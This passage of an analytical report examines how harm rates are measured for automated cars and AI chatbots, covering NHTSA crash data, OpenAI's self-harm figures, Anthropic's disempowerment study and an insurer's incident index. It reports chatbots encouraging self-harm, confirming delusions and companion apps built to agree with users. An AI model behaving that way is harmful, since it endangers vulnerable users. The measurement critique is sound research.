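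Before-and-after counts are hard to interpret because fleets grew rapidly. Jang's data contain 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and 1,622 from January 2025 to August 2026, so reports rose despite the narrower rule. The share of severe crashes is more informative. If the amendment had removed 40% of reports, as in the invented fleet, the share involving an airbag deployment or more than a very minor injury should have risen from 12.4% to about 21%. In Jang's data it rose only to 13.3%. The new threshold may therefore have removed few reports, but the rise may also have been small because the later period includes five and a half months under the old rule or because crashes became milder.

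### Why the regulator does not collect mileage

The order requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. In April 2026, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to make every fleet report monthly mileage by location. It also asked for each crash report to be labeled as five-day or monthly, because five-day crashes are more like the ones human drivers report to the police.

NHTSA refused to collect mileage in a notice that May, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). It described the order as an early-warning system for safety defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It said that collecting mileage would change the order's focus and add to companies' work, and that investigators can already ask for mileage when they follow up a crash. NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses, again because of the extra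 work.

The argument about purpose is reasonable, because an investigator who wants to know why a car drove into a flooded road needs details of that event, not a national crash rate. The argument about workload is weaker. NHTSA expects the order to take companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. If each of the 67 companies with automated cars spent two hours a month reporting mileage, the same time NHTSA allows for one crash report, the total would rise by about 8%. Waymo already publishes its mileage figures voluntarily and told Claims Journal that it supports stronger reporting requirements.

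Because of this refusal, nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates. IIHS counted 10 police-reportable crashes for Zoox, which could be a good or bad record depending on how far its cars drove. Abraham and colleagues estimated a rate by dividing driving incidents in the AI Incident Database by the autonomous miles that companies reported in California. They got 1.67 incidents per million miles, close to a national figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. But their incidents came from several states and included near misses, while the miles came from California alone. They rightly advise caution about the comparison.

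NHTSA has said it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give the public another chance to ask for mileage. IIHS wants a change soon because reading every report by hand will not be practical as fleets grow. Language models could do some of that reading, but in Jang's tests, edits that should have made no difference, such as changing the company's name, altered the model's classification in about 18% of cases.

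### Cars that still need a driver

Crash rates are much less reliable for driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises. NHTSA expects about 3,700 crash reports a year for these systems. Companies must report only crashes that involve a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a vulnerable road user, and they can report only crashes they know about.

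Whether a manufacturer learns of a crash depends on the data the car sends. Most of these vehicles are privately owned, and some send the manufacturer detailed data almost immediately while others send little. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with good data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more.

The denominator is also harder to interpret, because drivers choose when to switch the system on. Tesla used to publish figures in which its cars crashed 43% less often with its Autopilot system in use than with only active safety features. In *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data*, Goodall (2023) found that adjusting for road type cut this difference to 10%, because drivers used Autopilot mainly on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Goodall also estimated that adjusting for drivers' ages would raise Tesla's reported crash rates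 by 11%, but he couldn't properly compare those rates with the general public's because Tesla had not made clear how severe a crash had to be to count.

Those numbers are for older cars and software. In November 2025 Tesla began publishing collision figures for its newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), with highways separate from other roads. This separation deals with the largest distortion Goodall found, but it can't remove the effect of drivers choosing when to use the system on each kind of road. If people turn it off in heavy rain or at junctions where it has made mistakes before, the miles it drives will be easier than the miles they drive themselves.

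## Chatbots and self-harm: a rate built from company figures

People talk to chatbots about suicide in private, so outsiders who want a harm rate for these conversations depend on what companies disclose. The main source is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also reports that an October 2025 update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, cut undesired replies, meaning those that don't fully comply with its written guidelines for such conversations, by 65% to 80%.

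### Live traffic and hard cases

OpenAI measured some figures in ordinary use and others on test conversations it chose because models tend to fail on them. The table's software-graded row shows falls in the failure rate, calculated from OpenAI's test scores.

| | Measured on | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis, mania and similar | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | Live traffic | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
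| Share of messages | Live traffic | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies, August to October version of GPT-5 | Live traffic | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Same two versions, graded by software | Hard cases | 61% | 89% | 94% |
| Fall from the older GPT-4o to the October version, graded by clinicians | Hard cases | 52% | 39% | 42% |

Testing a model on cases that earlier models handled badly can exaggerate an improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built these tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. A chatbot's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so some of those failures may have been due to chance. Suppose a model fails at random on 10% of prompts, and its developer collects the ones it failed. If the developer runs the same model on those prompts again, it will fail on only about 10% of them, so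 the failure rate will seem to fall from 100% to 10% even though the model hasn't changed. Real failures are more repeatable than that, but the effect may help to explain why the psychosis and mania score jumped from 27% to 92% while the improvement in live traffic was smaller.

OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* nevertheless reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help such as crisis lines "9% of the time". The 9% appears to be the remainder from the 91% score on hard suicide and self-harm cases.

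The live figures are better evidence about ordinary users, but OpenAI published only the percentage drop, not the rates before and after it. A 65% drop could mean undesired replies fell from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

OpenAI also cautions that small differences in measurement can change its figures a lot, because the conversations are so rare. In an invented example, a detector flags 1,500 users in a million (0.15%), and 1,000 of them are false alarms. If a better detector halves the false alarms, the share of users flagged drops to 0.10%, although nobody's state of mind has changed. If 50 of the 500 users in real danger get an undesired reply and everyone else gets a good one, the rate of undesired replies among flagged users rises from 3.3% to 5%, which makes the chatbot look worse although its replies are the same.

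Clinicians don't always agree on what a good reply is. In OpenAI's reviews, they reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two equally likely labels would agree half the time.

OpenAI's later figures are harder to use because they come from hard cases and have no starting level. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several conversations. If the 50% is a relative gain, safe responses might have risen from 40% to 60%, which cuts failures by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which cuts them by three quarters. The update gives no new estimate of how many users are at risk, although ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's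 *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

Comparable figures from other companies are scarce. Mengesha and colleagues note that by May 2026 Google had not released the share of Gemini users who have such conversations. For Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and companions, they give only the number of monthly users.

### Rebuilding the estimate

Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to produce the earlier estimate that chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in a shrinking share of US conversations about self-harm. They first estimated how many people in the United States used any chatbot each week. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. Roughly 18% of them were in the United States, and ChatGPT's share of visits to the main chatbots fell from about 75% to 60%.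 For January 2024, that gives 140 million × 0.18 / 0.75, or 34 million weekly US users of any chatbot. The estimate for December 2025 is 243 million.

They then assumed that 0.15% of these users had a conversation about suicide or self-harm each week, or 51,000 users at the start and about 365,000 at the end. Finally, they estimated from OpenAI's results on hard cases that 60% of such conversations went badly until July 2025, 20% in August and September (after GPT-5 came out), and 8% from October.

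The next table reconstructs the calculation from these inputs, assuming US use grew linearly within each year. Its totals match the published ones after rounding.

| Period | Conversations at risk (millions) | Share that went badly | Harmful conversations (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2024** | 4.0 | 60% | 2.4 |
| January–July 2025 | 5.4 | 60% | 3.2 |
| August–September 2025 | 2.5 | 20% | 0.5 |
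| October–December 2025 | 4.4 | 8% | 0.4 |
| **All of 2025** | 12.3 | 33% | 4.1 |

The rate therefore fell from 0.60 to 0.33 while the total rose. Harm grew by a factor of 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so the new rate is 1.7 / 3, or about 0.56 times the old one. Mengesha and colleagues invert the division as 3/1.7, which would be 1.76, but their stated result of 0.55 is right apart from rounding.

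On these inputs, harmful conversations peaked at about 650,000 in July 2025 and fell to about 130,000 in December, roughly the same as in January 2024. The increase in the annual totals therefore doesn't mean that harm was still growing at the end of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

### Testing the fall

The user numbers have little effect on the rate. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying conversations at risk by the share that went badly, so dividing the first number by the second gives that share again. User numbers affect the 2025 rate only by giving more weight to the later months. The rate falls entirely because that share drops from 60% to 20% to 8%, based on one company's test results.

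OpenAI chose its test cases for their difficulty, so ordinary conversations probably go badly less often, and the figures of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high. The trend could still be right if failure rates in live traffic were lower by the same proportion throughout. The drop from 20% to 8% has some support, because it is a 60% fall and OpenAI reports a 65% fall in live traffic. OpenAI gives no live figure for the earlier drop from 60% to 20%. Together, the two drops amount to an 87% fall between GPT-4o and the October model, but the clinicians who compared those models on hard cases found only a 52% fall.

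The table gives the estimate under other assumptions. In the second row, the failure rate stays at 60% until October 2025 and then falls by 52%, the clinicians' figure. In the third, ChatGPT has 65% of chatbot use in late 2025 and other chatbots keep failing 60% of the time.

| Assumption | Rate in 2024 | Rate in 2025 | Change in rate | Harmful conversations (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.60 | 0.33 | −44% | 2.4 → 4.0 |
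| Clinicians' comparison | 0.60 | 0.49 | −19% | 2.4 → 6.0 |
| Only ChatGPT improved | 0.60 | 0.43 | −29% | 2.4 → 5.2 |
| Share of users at risk was 0.30% in 2024 | 0.60 | 0.33 | −44% | 4.8 → 4.0 |

The rate falls in every row, by between a fifth and almost a half. The total is less certain because OpenAI estimated the 0.15% in autumn 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues applied it back to January 2024, when ChatGPT had about a sixth as many users. Users who joined later may have been more or less likely to be in crisis, and the way people used chatbots was also changing. One survey they cite found that 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information by December 2025, twice as many as in 2024. If more than about 0.26% of users were at risk each week in 2024, the number of harmful conversations fell between the two years.

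The user count also looks too high. The estimate of 243 million weekly US users nearly equals the number of American adults who are online, 249 million. Scaling up from ChatGPT's share of visits double-counts people who use both ChatGPT and Gemini. The 12 million figure also counts each week a person was at risk, so someone in crisis for ten weeks adds ten to it.

Mengesha and colleagues sort each trend into one of four trajectories:

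- **Escalating:** exposure and harm per exposure both rise.
- **Mitigating:** exposure rises and harm per exposure falls.
- **Concentrating:** exposure falls and harm per exposure rises.
- **Receding:** both fall.

They express uncertainty by giving each estimate a factor. They chose a factor of 2 for both harm figures, which means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and double the estimate. For exposure they chose 1.5. They then draw thousands of random values from these ranges and weight each trajectory by how often it comes up. For self-harm, the weights are 58.6% mitigating, 9.8% escalating and 31.6% unclassifiable.

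The 58.6% is not the probability that the rate fell, because after counting the draws, the method moves weight to "unclassifiable" whenever they disagree about a trend's direction. Without that adjustment, the same inputs give about 82% mitigating, 14% escalating and 4% unclassifiable.

Neither set of weights captures the main uncertainty. The method draws harm and exposure independently, which makes the rate look less certain than it should, because the same user numbers went into both and their errors mostly cancel in the rate. On the other hand, the factors are rough guesses, and random draws can't show whether OpenAI's hard cases represent real conversations on every chatbot.

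### What the incident databases add

Mengesha and colleagues also searched the AIID for matching incidents and found 2 for 2024, both suicides, and 12 for 2025. Using their language model, they estimated 2 harms for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, a rise of at least 5,000-fold.

Only six of the 12 entries for 2025 describe an individual who died, self-harmed or had suicidal thoughts. Three describe safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to respond badly. The other three are composite stories about a general pattern, and two of these account for almost the whole increase. One covers chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms including suicide. The other covers OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The language model counted those users in the numerator as harmed, although they are part of the exposed population in the denominator.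 A company that discloses how many of its users are in crisis can therefore seem to have caused thousands of new incidents.

Counting only individual cases gives 2 and 6, a threefold rise that matches the estimated growth in exposure. The rate of cases per conversation at risk would then be unchanged, but the counts are too small to establish this, and reporters were also paying more attention to the subject by 2025. The OECD's database holds even fewer distinct cases once duplicates and composite stories are removed.

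### Teenagers and companion apps

Most of the widely reported suicides involve teenagers, but the estimate doesn't separate teenagers from adults. The teenage rate could have risen or fallen and still be consistent with an overall rate of 0.33. For example, if teenagers had a tenth of the conversations at risk and their rate rose from 0.60 to 0.70, the overall rate would still drop to 0.33 as long as the adult rate fell to 0.29.

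Companion apps are missing for a similar reason. Character.AI had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025, far fewer than ChatGPT, so including it would barely change an average. But these apps are popular with teenagers, and their makers design them to agree with users. In a 2025 survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 52% of US teenagers regularly used AI companions, and 12% used them for emotional support. OpenAI's tests can't show whether companion apps became safer.

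OpenAI has since reported that teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). The low average is not very reassuring, because in many of the reported suicides the person had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. The small group of very heavy users needs its own harm rate. OpenAI also reported that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes, but nobody can tell whether the reminders work without knowing how many would have stopped anyway.

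An outside test, the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* from the Youth AI Safety Institute at the non-profit Common Sense Media, was less encouraging. It used more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August 2026. Some protections held up, such as refusing explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed and some got worse. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert.

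OpenAI objects that most of these tests may have ended before the alerts were active, since linking two accounts can take hours. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, gives Common Sense Media's reply that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered a notice. Even if OpenAI is right about the new accounts, an alert that takes weeks is of little use in a crisis. OpenAI could resolve much of the dispute by publishing how long alerts take and how many cases they miss. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists both among the unknowns, along with how well OpenAI identifies teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age. If OpenAI counts many of them as adults, a rate for known teenagers leaves out some of those most at risk.

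### A bad reply is not an injury

The numerator in this estimate counts undesired replies, most of which probably injure nobody. Undesired replies and injuries can also change at different speeds. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 conversations at risk get an undesired reply. In 90 the chatbot is kind but doesn't mention a helpline, and in 10 it encourages the user. If an update cuts the first group to 25 and leaves the second at 10, undesired replies fall by 65%, but the most dangerous ones are as common as before. OpenAI's published figures don't separate these two kinds of reply.

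Replies can also prevent harm. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a full analysis would subtract the harm that AI use avoids, and some people who confide in a chatbot might otherwise have told nobody. Counting bad replies can show whether a chatbot follows its guidelines more often, but not whether fewer of its users die.

### Changed users or changed behaviour

*Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's study of Claude, uses a different numerator and finds a trend in the opposite direction. It covers conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, leave moral judgements to the chatbot or act against their own values. In 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, 0.076% had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed severe vulnerability. This rate can't be compared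 with OpenAI's 0.15%, which counts users per week instead of conversations and covers only suicidal planning or intent.

The overall rate in these data depends heavily on case mix. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of use. If ten percentage points of use moved from software to relationships and lifestyle, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.7 points even if Claude behaved the same way.

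The rise mentioned earlier, in conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, was sharpest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers don't attribute the rise to the new models, partly because it happened gradually over months. They also couldn't tell whether users had become more vulnerable or just more open.

Better models could have caused part of the rise by giving users fewer mistakes to complain about. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 400 are complaints about ordinary mistakes. If better models halve those complaints, 800 rated conversations remain, and the disempowering share rises from 5% to 6.25% even though the number of disempowering conversations is still 50.

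One advantage of the study over the self-harm estimate is that its researchers applied the same classifier to every month, so a new detector can't explain the trend. They had to use rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. Ratings are a poor way to find this kind of harm, though, since users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others. The trend also depends on the numerator. Signs that users had actually acted on a false belief or regretted following Claude's advice became more common in summer 2025 too, but declined by the end of the year.

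OpenAI's 65% figure is less likely to reflect changes in who uses the product, because it compares two versions released less than two months apart. Together, this figure and the tests on hard cases make it very likely that ChatGPT's replies improved in autumn 2025. The comparison between 2024 and 2025 is much weaker evidence, because ChatGPT's user base grew several times over.

### Measurements that would settle it

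OpenAI could settle the question for ChatGPT if it still has the conversations. It could draw random samples of conversations at risk from before and after each update, remove the dates and model names, and have clinicians grade them all by the same guidelines. With 1,000 conversations per sample, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points when 8% go badly and 3 points when 60% do. Adults and under-18s would need separate samples, as would short and very long conversations. Grading replies that encourage self-harm separately from those that only omit a helpline would show whether the worst failures had become rarer.

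If the old conversations are gone, OpenAI could give the old and new models the same user messages and compare their next replies. This would hold the mix of users fixed but miss failures that build up over a long exchange, because a different reply would have led the user to write something else.

A rate for all chatbots would need the same grading from Google, Character.AI and others, weighted by how many at-risk conversations each product has. To estimate those numbers, each company would have to repeat its count of users in danger with one detector and publish how often that detector raises false alarms and misses real cases. To measure injuries, researchers would have to look beyond the chat logs, for example by asking consenting users about self-harm some months later and comparing them with similar people who had not confided in a chatbot.

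## A published index in which AI incidents per unit of use fell by 80%

An appendix to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026) reports that AI incidents per unit of use fell by 80%. The index is meant to be an AI counterpart to road deaths per mile driven, but it is much harder to interpret because it combines every kind of harm across all generative AI products.

The report lists 37 authors, including people from insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that they don't necessarily endorse every claim in it. The lead organisation, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), produced the index. AIUC certifies and insures AI agents, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, and also audits them, according to Fortune (2025). It gains if businesses think agents are safe enough to deploy, but also if they worry enough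 to buy insurance, so its commercial interest doesn't clearly favour a falling index. The report's key takeaways omit the index and warn that insurability "is trending the wrong way", partly because the worst losses seem to be growing. Rosanes likewise leads with the risks hidden in insurers' existing policies.

### How AIUC built the index

AIUC combined four data series on incidents and five on usage. It set each series to 1 in 2023, then averaged each group, counting business spending twice to balance the consumer figures.

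| Series | What it counts | Level in 2025 (2023 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Incidents** | | |
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Reported incidents involving generative AI | 2.2 |
| Lawsuits | Suits over generative AI, from a George Washington University database | 3.0 |
| OpenAI | Notices under EU law, moderation actions and content reported to NCMEC | 146 |
| Anthropic | Banned accounts and content reported to NCMEC | No 2023 value to divide by |
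| **Usage** | | |
| ChatGPT | Weekly users | 8.5 |
| Gemini | Monthly users | 106 |
| Business spending | Payments for access to AI models | 25 |
| ChatGPT messages | Messages per day | No 2023 value to divide by |
| Tokens | Text processed by AI models | Apparently not used |

The incident index reached 3.77 in 2025 and the usage index reached 19.26. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.196, so incidents per unit of use were at 19.6% of their starting level, a fall of about 80%.

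The appendix describes both indices as arithmetic means, but the published figures cannot be. Dropping one of four series can raise an arithmetic mean by a third at most, whereas dropping the AIID raises AIUC's incident index from 3.77 to 5.94, or by 58%. The figures do match a harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the numbers and then takes the reciprocal of the result:

**3 / (1/2.18 + 1/3.03 + 1/145.8) = 3.77**

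Without the token counts, the same formula reproduces the usage index and its published variants, so it can be used to recover the table's figures for ChatGPT and Gemini users. A harmonic mean stays close to the slowest-growing series. For example, the harmonic mean of 2 and 100 is 3.9, while their arithmetic mean is 51.

The choice of average determines whether the ratio falls at all. The next table applies three kinds of average to the same series. The geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root, is often used to average growth factors.

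| Type of average | Incidents | Usage | Change in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic (matches the published figures) | 3.77 | 19.26 | −80% |
| Geometric | 9.9 | 27.4 | −64% |
| Arithmetic (as described) | 50 | 41 | +22% |

The 22% rise comes entirely from OpenAI's series, which started from a very low level and grew partly because the company found and reported more, so it is not evidence that AI became more dangerous. Without that series, the version using an arithmetic average falls by 94%. But a result that can change from −80% to +22% depending on the type of average is fragile, and AIUC should publish the calculation so that others can see which average it used.

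### What the 45 variants test

AIUC checked its result by leaving out each of the nine series in turn, and then each possible pair. The ratio fell in 44 of these 45 variants. With only one series removed, it ended between 11.2% and 30.9% of its 2023 level.

The exception leaves out both the AIID and the lawsuits, so only the company figures remain in the numerator, and the ratio rises more than sevenfold. AIUC attributes this to missing data for 2023, which is a fair explanation because two of OpenAI's three channels have no figures for that year. But this pair of sources does drive the result, contrary to the appendix's conclusion that no pair does.

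The 45 variants also amount to fewer than 45 separate tests, because leaving out a series with no 2023 value does not change the 2025 figure. If three of the nine series have no 2023 value, as the arithmetic implies, the variants produce only 22 different results, one of which is the original.

The tests show how much the finding depends on particular series, but they cannot detect a bias that all the series share. Suppose harm per use stayed the same while use grew 20-fold, and every source's detection rate dropped to a fifth of its old level. Each incident series would grow fourfold, so all 45 variants would show an 80% fall in the ratio, whichever series AIUC left out, even though the systems were no safer.

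### Harms, blocked attempts and lawsuits

The incident index averages three kinds of event. The AIID records harms and near misses, the companies mostly count attempts they stopped, and the lawsuits are allegations. AIUC calls the index "a very noisy signal" of how often AI goes wrong or nearly does.

Copyright suits are especially unsuited to a per-use rate, because many concern the material a company used to train its model. AIUC deliberately kept cases that mention training collections such as Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. If customers use a model ten times as much, its developer does not face ten times as many suits over the same training data, so these suits per unit of use fall even if the model does not improve.

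The lawsuit series is also small. After removing duplicates and filtering for generative AI, AIUC had 173 suits over the three years, and the yearly count grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year on average. Elsewhere the report cites a count of about 800 AI-related suits by US consumers in 2025, 2.4 times as many as in 2024. The usage index grew much faster than either count, by an average factor of 4.4 a year, so a different count would probably make the fall smaller but not reverse it.

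Businesses that use AI agents hardly appear in public records of this kind. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports the same gap in a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Companies rarely announce that an agent has corrupted a database or paid the wrong supplier, and AIUC admits that the true number of such failures is unknown. The index is therefore least informative about the customers AIUC wants to insure.

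### Whether prevented harms make the fall conservative

AIUC argues that the true improvement is larger than the published one because its company figures inflate the incident index. Those figures include harms that the companies prevented, for example by banning accounts before they did damage.

Inflating a count doesn't necessarily inflate its growth, though. Suppose real harms double from 100 to 200 while a company also counts the attempts it blocks:

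| Blocked attempts | Total counted | Growth in the total | Growth in real harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 → 600 | 400 → 800 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 300 → 1,500 | 400 → 1,700 | 4.25 times | 2 times |
| 300 → 300 | 400 → 500 | 1.25 times | 2 times |

In the first row, blocked attempts quadruple the count in both years, so they don't affect the index. The fall in the ratio is conservative only in the second row, where blocked attempts grow faster than real harms. In the third, counting them makes the trend look better than it is. AIUC's similar argument about duplicate notices to OpenAI has the same weakness, since a steady share of duplicates doesn't affect the trend either.

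The second row probably applies to OpenAI. Reports and moderation actions grew so fast that real harms are unlikely to have grown as much. But the correction would be small, because differences in the growth of such a fast-growing series have little effect on a harmonic mean. If OpenAI's series had grown 1,000-fold instead of 146-fold, the incident index would have been 3.80 instead of 3.77. If it had grown only as fast as the lawsuits, the ratio would have fallen by 86% instead of 80%.

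### Which use the index divides by

The usage series grew between 8-fold and 106-fold, so the fall in the incident rate depends heavily on which one is the denominator. One of AIUC's charts shows a 91% fall in AIID incidents per unit of business spending. Dividing the same incidents by ChatGPT's weekly users would give a fall of 74%.

AIUC acknowledges the usual flaws of user numbers and spending as measures of use. It also warns that reasoning models inflate the token counts, because they can use orders of magnitude more text for a slightly better answer, and that Google inflates them by adding AI to its search results.

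A more serious problem is that the numerator and denominator don't match. AIUC says that most of the recorded incidents occur among consumers, yet it counts business spending twice in the denominator. Suppose that all recorded harm comes from consumer chat, that consumer chat grew in line with ChatGPT's users, and that each chat stayed equally dangerous. Harms would have grown by a factor of 8.45. Dividing that by the denominator's 19.26-fold growth gives 0.44, so the index would have fallen by 56% with no improvement in safety.

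Recorded incidents rose 3.77 times instead of 8.45, a further factor of 0.45. Multiplying 0.44 by 0.45 gives the published 0.20. On this assumption, about half of the proportional fall comes from dividing consumer incidents by other kinds of use. The assumption is probably too harsh on AIUC, because people also send more messages than they used to. ChatGPT's daily messages grew 5.8 times between 2024 and 2025 alone, so the number of users understates the growth in consumer exposure.

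The index has no strata, so it can't separate safer products from a shift towards safer uses. Business customers may have added mostly coding and document work, which rarely produces a news story or a lawsuit. AIUC acknowledges part of this by suggesting that the decline also reflects people learning where AI works reliably. If customers stop asking a chatbot for legal citations because it invents them, incidents per use fall even though the chatbot is no more reliable.

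### Weaker detection and late reports

By the test described earlier, weaker detection can explain the whole fall only if detection dropped to about a fifth of its 2023 level. That is a large drop, but the AIID depends on journalists and volunteers, whose capacity to record incidents probably grew much more slowly than AI use.

AIUC suspects that detection got worse. Growing public interest in AI brings in more reports, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy, and AIUC believes that the growth in underreporting "heavily dominates". If so, the true rate fell by less than the index. But Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AIID, told TIME that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny, which would mean that the true rate fell further than the index. Neither AIUC nor Atherton gives a measurement, but the earlier check against court records or insurance claims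 could provide one.

Late reports matter much less here. AIUC consulted the AIID in May 2026, when incidents from 2023 had had more than two years to be reported and those from 2025 only a few months. The database's total for 2023 grew by a little over a fifth in the year after its first count. If the 2025 figure grows by the same proportion, the ratio will be 22% of its 2023 level instead of 19.6%. Lawsuits lag longer, since a suit filed in 2025 may concern events in 2023, but a constant lag cancels out of the comparison between years if use grows at a steady rate.

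### The one comparison within a company

Only one of AIUC's charts compares incidents and usage at the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 and ChatGPT's daily messages by a factor of 5.8, so actions and reports per message fell by 12.5%. The main index, by comparison, fell by an average of 56% a year.

The smaller fall could still reflect a large improvement because, as AIUC points out, OpenAI was investing in detection, which would uncover more incidents. The true rate fell by only an eighth if detection did not change, but by 56%, in line with the main index, if OpenAI's detection probability doubled during the year. OpenAI could settle this by running the same detection software on samples of messages from both years.

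The numerator and denominator also cover different places. Two of OpenAI's three channels come from its reports under the EU's Digital Services Act and the third goes to an American organisation, but the messages in the denominator come from all over the world. If ChatGPT's use grew fastest in India, the denominator would grow without a matching rise in European notices.

A company's policy can easily dominate such figures. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a feature that let search engines find conversations users had shared, and removed the links in bulk. AIUC found these removals in the 2024 data, where they made up more than 80% of the moderation actions OpenAI took on its own initiative. Including them would have made that series start at least five times higher and exaggerated the improvement in 2025. AIUC rightly left them out, although doing so weakened its own finding.

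### The case for a directional finding

AIUC claims only that usage is rising "substantially faster than incidents", whichever sources one prefers. It stresses that three yearly values cannot establish a statistically significant trend, that several series lack a proper starting point, and that the ratio does not measure the absolute level of risk or the size of losses.

The claim that publicly recorded incidents fell per unit of use is sound, and it doesn't need an index. Lawsuits, the faster-growing of the two public counts, tripled, while ChatGPT's weekly users, the slowest-growing measure of use, rose more than eightfold, so the claim holds under any method of averaging.

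AIUC goes further, saying this suggests AI systems "are becoming more reliable per unit of usage". It cites better scores on tests of accuracy and harmlessness, which make the claim plausible. But the index adds little to those tests, because growing underreporting and a shift towards routine business use could produce the same fall. AIUC considers growing underreporting likely.

### Other indices and a stratified version

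Other researchers have tried to adjust incident counts in narrower ways. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the popularity of eight open-source tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted the stars that users give to projects they like, halved the value of each star every 24 months, and used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for public attention. This at least matches one kind of harm with tools that can cause it. However, stars don't measure how many deepfakes people made with a tool, and the estimate leaves out the commercial apps that many people use.

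The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage, without accounting for how much AI is used. A general increase in AI news doesn't affect these shares, so they are useful for seeing where attention is moving. But the share for privacy can fall because newspapers print more about deepfakes, even if privacy harms per use are rising.

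A stratified version of AIUC's index would calculate a separate ratio for each kind of use before combining them. Researchers could use language models to sort the incidents for the numerators. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared seven models' labels with labels that human reviewers had agreed on. For severity, domain and cause, several models matched or beat the level of agreement between the humans without any special adjustment, so researchers could classify thousands of incidents consistently and reclassify the old ones whenever they change models.

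The denominators are the harder part. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists the fields a shared incident database should contain, including system type, harm type, estimated loss and dates, but not measures of use. Developers would have to publish use in the same categories as the incidents. Insurers could start with their own customers, since the report also proposes that they track policyholders' AI use through the model providers. An insurer could then divide claims over wrongly paid refunds by the number of refunds its customers' agents handled, and calculate a separate rate for coding agents.

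To combine the rates, the analyst would also need a reference mix. The 2023 mix would be a poor choice because few businesses used agents then, so agent failures would carry almost no weight. A recent mix, applied to every year in which each kind of use existed, would better reflect the risks that insurers now cover.

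## Publishing a harm rate that outsiders can check

Outsiders had to work out from the results which type of average AIUC used. OpenAI's 65% fall in undesired replies is even harder to check, because the company published neither the rates nor the counts behind it. About a page of extra information would have prevented both problems. People would read it, since 95% of respondents to the questionnaire by Mengesha and colleagues said they would use other people's results if the method was sound.

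### What to publish

The next two tables are a complete release from a fictional chatbot provider. The harm it reports is a reply that recommends more of a medicine than the label allows.

| Question about | Period | Conversations (millions) | Harms | Harms per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adult's dose | July–December 2025 | 4.0 | 400 | 100 | 90–110 |
| | January–June 2026 | 7.2 | 576 | 80 | 74–87 |
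| A child's dose | July–December 2025 | 1.0 | 300 | 300 | 267–336 |
| | January–June 2026 | 0.8 | 216 | 270 | 235–309 |
| **All** | July–December 2025 | 5.0 | 700 | 140 | 130–151 |
| | January–June 2026 | 8.0 | 792 | 99 | 92–106 |
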